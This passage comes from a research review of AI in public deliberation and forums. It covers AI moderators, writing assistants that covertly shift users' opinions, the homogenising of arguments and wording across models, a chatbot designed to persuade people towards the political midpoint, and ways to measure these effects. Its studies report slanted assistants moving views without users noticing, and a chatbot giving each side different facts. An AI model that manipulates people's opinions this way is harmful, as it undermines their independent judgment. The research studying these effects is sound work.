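A follow-up a year later, just before the 2022 congressional elections, compared people who had deliberated with the control group. Among those who considered climate change most important, people who had deliberated were 10% more likely to support Democratic control of Congress. Among those who considered it unimportant, they were 23% less likely to do so. Deliberation seems to have made participants' votes fit their views on climate more closely. This evidence is weaker than a simple comparison of the two groups would be, because deliberating may have changed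 who considered the issue important.

None of these results isolates the moderator's effect. Participants also had the briefings, experts and discussions that are part of any deliberative poll, and the control group had none of these. A human moderator might have produced the same changes. Participants rated the platform as highly as participants in other projects had rated human moderators, but those projects involved different people and topics. The organisers could learn much more by giving every group the same briefings and randomly assigning human moderators to half of the groups.

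### The Finnish experiment

*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a Finnish experiment in spring 2026 in which about 400 university students discussed the use of AI in higher education. The experiment used random assignment to separate two jobs an AI might do: some students had AI help with learning about the topic, some with bringing different viewpoints together, some with both and some with neither.

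With all four combinations, the team can see whether the two kinds of help add up or interfere with each other. For instance, if students who learned with AI gained ten points on a knowledge test, but only two when an AI also merged their viewpoints, the merging might have discouraged them from working things out. The surveys cover knowledge, attitudes, trust and the perceived quality of the discussion. The conference abstract gives no results yet. The knowledge scores will be the most relevant here, although students discussing AI may react to it differently from residents discussing a road.

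### Forums that score forecasts

Forecasting sites avoid the main weakness of the other forums, because events eventually show who was right. On Metaculus, members give probabilities for questions such as whether a law will pass by a certain date, and the site scores them once the outcome is known. Metaculus has also run tournaments for AI bots, which can show how well bots forecast but not whether people forecast better after reading what a bot has written.

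A site could test that by randomly choosing which questions a labelled bot posts its reasoning on, and asking members for a private forecast before and after they read it. Over many questions, the change in their Brier scores would show whether the bot had improved members' forecasts or just made them more confident. Comparing members' later forecasts on questions without the bot would show whether they had learned anything they could use without it.

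### Who takes part, and compared with whom

Most people in these studies chose to join the discussion. Members of Change My View had asked for opposing arguments, and people who tag Grok at least want an answer. They may be easier to persuade or more careful than those who scroll past. The deliberative poll began with a representative sample, but people willing to spend a weekend discussing energy policy may still differ from people who only fill in a survey, even after statistical adjustment.

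The platforms also keep changing. Miller and colleagues had to pause updates to their writer for four weeks to measure a stable system. Renault and colleagues found that versions of Grok available to developers agreed with fact-checkers more often than the Grok that replied on X, so the model's name doesn't fully identify what users were reading. Last year's results may therefore not apply to the system a moderator is using now.

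The lack of a control group is easier to fix. X could show an AI note to a random half of the people who see a post, then ask both halves a week later whether the post's claim was true and how sure they were. The test would need to include posts on which the note later proved wrong, to measure whether people can resist a mistaken AI. Users could agree to such tests in advance without learning which half they were in, a choice that members of Change My View never had.

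## Measurements of homogenised opinion

An AI used by many forums could make their members more alike, even if each conversation looked healthy. People can lose variety in their conclusions, arguments and wording, and one kind of loss can happen without the others. For example, two residents may both oppose a parking charge, one because it would hurt shops and the other because it would push cars into side streets. If both ask a chatbot to polish their comments, their wording may also become more similar, even though their arguments still differ.

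### A measure for each kind

The simplest way to measure how much people's conclusions differ is by the spread of their ratings. Suppose five people rate a proposal 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour). After a discussion with an AI, they rate it 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, so the range narrows from 6 points to 2.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4 | 4 |
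| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Average distance from the middle of the scale | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Number of different ratings | 5 | 3 |

The same convergence of opinion would be a success to someone worried about polarisation and a loss to someone worried about diversity of views.

The ratings also cannot show whether anyone learned something. Suppose they were guesses at how many of a town's seven bus routes lose money. If four routes lose money, the average error fell from 1.6 to 0.4. If all seven do, the average error stayed at 3, and the one person who had guessed correctly switched to a wrong answer.

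Squared scores such as the Brier score can hide this, because:

average squared error = (average guess − truth)² + variance of the guesses

If all seven routes lose money, the mean squared error falls from 9 + 4 = 13 to 9 + 0.4 = 9.4, although the group's average guess is no closer to the truth. Researchers who report that an AI improved people's Brier scores should therefore also report whether the average guess moved towards the right answer.

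Researchers can count how many arguments are distinct. Larger groups repeat themselves more, so *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares samples of equal size. Its "unique rate" is the share of arguments in a sample that no other argument in the sample substantially repeats. If two of nine writers make the same argument, a random sample of five that includes one of them has a 50% chance of leaving out the other, so each writer's argument counts as half unique.

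For wording, software turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the lists:

similarity of A and B = (A · B) / (length of A × length of B)

Cosine similarity compares two texts, each represented as a list of numbers. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The average over all pairs of texts measures how alike the texts are. The score reflects wording and topic as well as meaning, so a high score doesn't prove that two people made the same point.

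### Writing aids that take a side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, configured to favour either a positive or a negative answer. People with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the negative assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

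Haste explains only part of the assistant's influence. People who finished quickly followed it more, but those who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences still moved towards its side. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of people whose opinion matched it thought the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose opinion opposed it.

GPT-3 is now an old model, but the result has held up with later ones. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues report two experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes them in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favour of standardised testing as people typed. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point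 closer to the AI's side than those of people who wrote alone. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, which had less effect.

The second experiment used GPT-4 and measured opinions weeks in advance. Some people learned before writing that the assistant was biased, and others straight afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the chatbot experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, however, a warning about political bias made people harder to persuade. People may find it easier to resist an opponent than a phrase in the middle of their own sentence. The interviews in *Reactive Writers* (2026) fit this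 explanation, because writers with an opinionated assistant moved from recalling their own ideas to judging and extending the AI's.

These experiments show that an assistant can move the average opinion, but the average can move without opinions becoming less varied. If the assistant raised everyone's rating by half a point, the spread would not change. The spread shrinks only if people who start far from the AI's position move more than people who start close to it. But when many people use the same assistant, it pushes them all in the same direction.

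### Writing aids that only edit

An assistant without an assigned opinion can also make texts more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after expert feedback. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to three models, including gpt-5-mini, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

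The students' revisions were small and changed the essays in different ways. The models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in a common direction, towards a region of the embedding map where no student's essay had been. This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to a claim that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently, which is closer to a recommendation to go ahead.

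The direction of the change can depend on the task. In the same paper's experiment on money and happiness, heavy users of AI wrote more neutral essays. But in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), AI help made writers seem more extreme in their politics and less open to changing their minds. A forum's comments could therefore sound alike while making its members look further apart than they are.

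People may not notice the loss of variety because each of them benefits. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from an AI improved individual stories but made them more similar. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes the likely mechanism in a study of brainstorming, where each ChatGPT user came up with more ideas but ChatGPT had offered similar ideas to different users.

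### Different models, similar answers

Using different models may add little variety, because their answers are often similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. Answers from the same model usually had an average similarity above 0.8, and answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced an identical nine-word motto for a social media page.

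Those figures are much higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 that the researchers found for random pairs of answers, partly because random pairs usually answer different requests and would have little in common whoever wrote them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, pairing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

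Some of the effect remained in this test. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team knows how often people today would. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that AI had written most of the "human" answers.

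*Argument Collapse* does compare models with human writers, and its subject is closer to what forums discuss. Kim and colleagues collected 1,039 short essays from 195 *New York Times* debates and had models from five companies answer the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended basic hygiene without the anxiety. Only two of the nine human writers argued that, and others wrote about religious ritual or the history of soap advertising.

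The gap probably exaggerates the difference between an AI and an ordinary forum. Editors had invited the human writers, presumably in part because they would say different things. The researchers also reduced each model's several answers to one representative argument, which removed any unusual ones. When they told the models to vary their answers as much as possible, 45% to 82% of the arguments were unique, depending on the model. But a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments people had made.

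The study measured the variety of arguments but not their quality, and a rare argument may be rare because it is bad. It did find a pressure towards sameness in two programs that predict which texts people will prefer, of the kind developers use in training. One favoured essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones in 67% of the debates compared, and the other did so in 75%. A forum that chose its AI's messages by predicted popularity could lose unusual arguments in the same way.

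### An experiment in which AI increased variety

Reading an AI's ideas may affect people differently from writing with its help. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024), 844 people ranked some example ideas and then suggested creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre. In some conditions all the examples came from earlier participants. In others, a few or many came from GPT-3.5, with or without a label saying so. Each new idea then became an example for later participants, much as posts in a thread prompt replies.

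Without AI, ideas became more alike as a chain went on. With many AI examples, this stopped, and the full set of ideas was more diverse but no more creative. Labelling the examples made no overall difference to diversity.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the AI's ideas interrupted a group settling into a pattern. Ideas from people outside the chain might have done the same, but no condition tested that. The task, thinking of uses for a tyre, also differs from forming an opinion about a policy. Still, the result is consistent with the ArgumentBot experiments, in which groups used more arguments when a bot posted ones they had missed. In both cases, the AI added ideas and people wrote their own responses.

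An AI may also have more influence in a group whose members already hold similar opinions. In the simulations in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a neutral AI changed collective opinion more in like-minded networks than in mixed ones. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis to test with people.

### A chatbot that moves people to the middle

Walter (2025) made convergence the goal in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, whereas most of these researchers treat it as a possible harm. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated how much their country should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). The experiment excluded people who chose the midpoint, 4, which meant keeping support at its current level. GPT-4o then spent up to six minutes trying to move each treated participant to 4. A control group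 talked about Ukraine with a version instructed not to change their opinion.

Most people kept their original rating, but on average the persuasive chatbot brought people 0.39 points closer to the middle than the control chatbot did. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank from 1.86 to 1.58 points, and the overall distribution of ratings also differed between the two groups. Some of the movement towards the middle remained a month later.

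By these measures, the five ratings in the example above would count as a clear improvement, whether or not the person who gave a 7 had the best reasons. Walter acknowledges that people agree on reducing polarisation until somebody has to pick a position, and uses the midpoint as a neutral reference. But the midpoint depends on how the researcher words the question. If the top of the scale had been "keep the current level of support", the same goal would have meant persuading people to accept a cut.

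Participants reported that the chatbot told them more that was new to them than the control chatbot did, and that they understood people with a different opinion better. All its prepared arguments had passed a fact-check. However, it knew each person's starting position and had separate arguments for moving each side towards the middle. Supporters and opponents of aid could therefore learn different true facts and move closer together without either side hearing all the arguments.

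A second experiment, in August 2025, compared the chatbot with paid human persuaders and a written list of the same arguments, this time on immigration. The three did not differ significantly, and people who read the list moved at least as far as those who talked to the chatbot. The experiment had no untreated group, so some of this change could have happened without any persuasion, because people at either end of a scale can only move inwards. If the list does work as well as the chatbot, forums have another reason to prefer a short text that they can check.

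### Whether a mix of AIs would help

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether AIs benefit from reviewing each other's work on 202 yes-or-no forecasting questions from a Metaculus tournament. Three AIs each made a forecast, read all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and then updated their own. The group's answer was the median of the three updated forecasts. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had three copies of one model. The AIs in a group either all saw the same background information or each saw a different part of it.

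The researchers scored the forecasts by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.69 either way.

| Models | Information | Log loss before review | After review | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
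| Different | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Identical | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
| Identical | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

Only the mixed models with shared information improved significantly, and that result would not be significant after a standard correction for running four tests. The gain was also small, equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of about 62% instead of 61%. Still, both mixed groups improved and neither identical group did, which matches the result from the panels of AI judges, where only mixed models gained accuracy.

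The mixed groups were already ahead before the review, by 0.024 with shared information and 0.042 with divided information. Taking the median of three different models' forecasts may therefore help at least as much as having the models discuss them, though these gaps could be due to chance. The experiment provides little evidence about pooling facts, because the background information did not measurably improve the forecasts' accuracy.

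Using different AI models seems to be a partial remedy. Five models with independent errors would be far better than five copies of one model, but real models' errors overlap. In *Argument Collapse*, pooling the five models' varied answers recovered 74% of people's distinct arguments, compared with 50% to 55% for a single model. The pooled answers included nearly every argument that several people had made, but only 68% of those that just one person had made, so a forum that wants the rest has to ask its members for them.

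Changing the AI's instructions takes fewer resources than adding models. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, or to write as a poet known for startling images. Among answers the researchers could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not clearly rise, and many more answers were hard to classify.

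### Other remedies

Asking forum members for a private judgment before the AI speaks won't make them immune to its influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people first judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI that the researchers had biased. They changed their answer in 33% of cases where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% where it agreed.

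The stronger reason to collect first judgments is that they record what members thought before the AI had any influence. Organisers can count those answers separately and see which ones the AI changed. Members may also benefit from writing down their reasons. Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete studies, told Science News that he uses AI only after recording his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea was his. That is a sensible habit, but his experiments did not test it.

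Forums can also report disagreement as a finding. In the example with five ratings, the average was 4 both times, but publishing all the ratings would reveal the change. Polis and generative social choice, which *Habermolt* contrasts with systems that produce one consensus statement, show that a forum can report disagreement at scale. To test whether this improves reasoning, researchers could give some readers a map of opinion and others a consensus statement, then ask both groups to explain the main objections.

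Links from a summary to the original comments would let members check what the AI left out. In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026), Beth Simone Noveck argues that automated summaries should preserve disagreement, let readers trace each point back to the evidence, and let the people they describe contest them. She does not test these proposals, and links help only if members follow them. A forum could plant a few errors in practice summaries and measure how many more of them readers catch with links than without.

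### When convergence is a success

Deliberation is meant to produce convergence on questions with a right answer, which addresses much of this worry. If five engineers disagree about whether a bridge is safe and then find the cracked beam, their loss of variety is not a problem. Similarly, a group that has refuted a bad argument should stop using it. Measuring a forum's success by diversity would count these corrections as losses.

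Researchers can distinguish learning from conformity by randomly assigning which side the AI argues on questions with known answers. Suppose 60 of 100 people start out right, and three-quarters of those who disagree with the AI give in to it. Then 90 end up right if the AI argues for the correct answer, but only 15 do if it argues for a wrong one. People who can recognise good arguments should switch to the wrong answer far less often. Opinion becomes less varied in both cases where people give in, so both would look like successes if judged only by the spread of opinion.

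Researchers also need to compare groups with each other, because variety can disappear between groups as well as within them. If five groups agree on a rating of 2 and five others agree on 6, the population still contains two well-developed positions that can challenge each other. If one AI leads all ten groups to 4, neither position remains. Groups that used the Habermas Machine became less divided, and the charity facilitators moved donations in a consistent direction across groups, so opinions can change in both ways, within groups and across them. Giving different groups different AIs, and some groups none, would show how much of the agreement between groups comes from sharing a system.

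On value questions, researchers can use the Ideological Turing Test to check whether people who have come to agree still understand the opposing view. Residents who come to support a Saturday parking charge, but can still make the case against it to its opponents' satisfaction, have changed their minds without forgetting the opposing argument. If they could make that case before the AI joined and no longer can, the forum has lost some understanding of the opposing view, which their ratings would not reveal.
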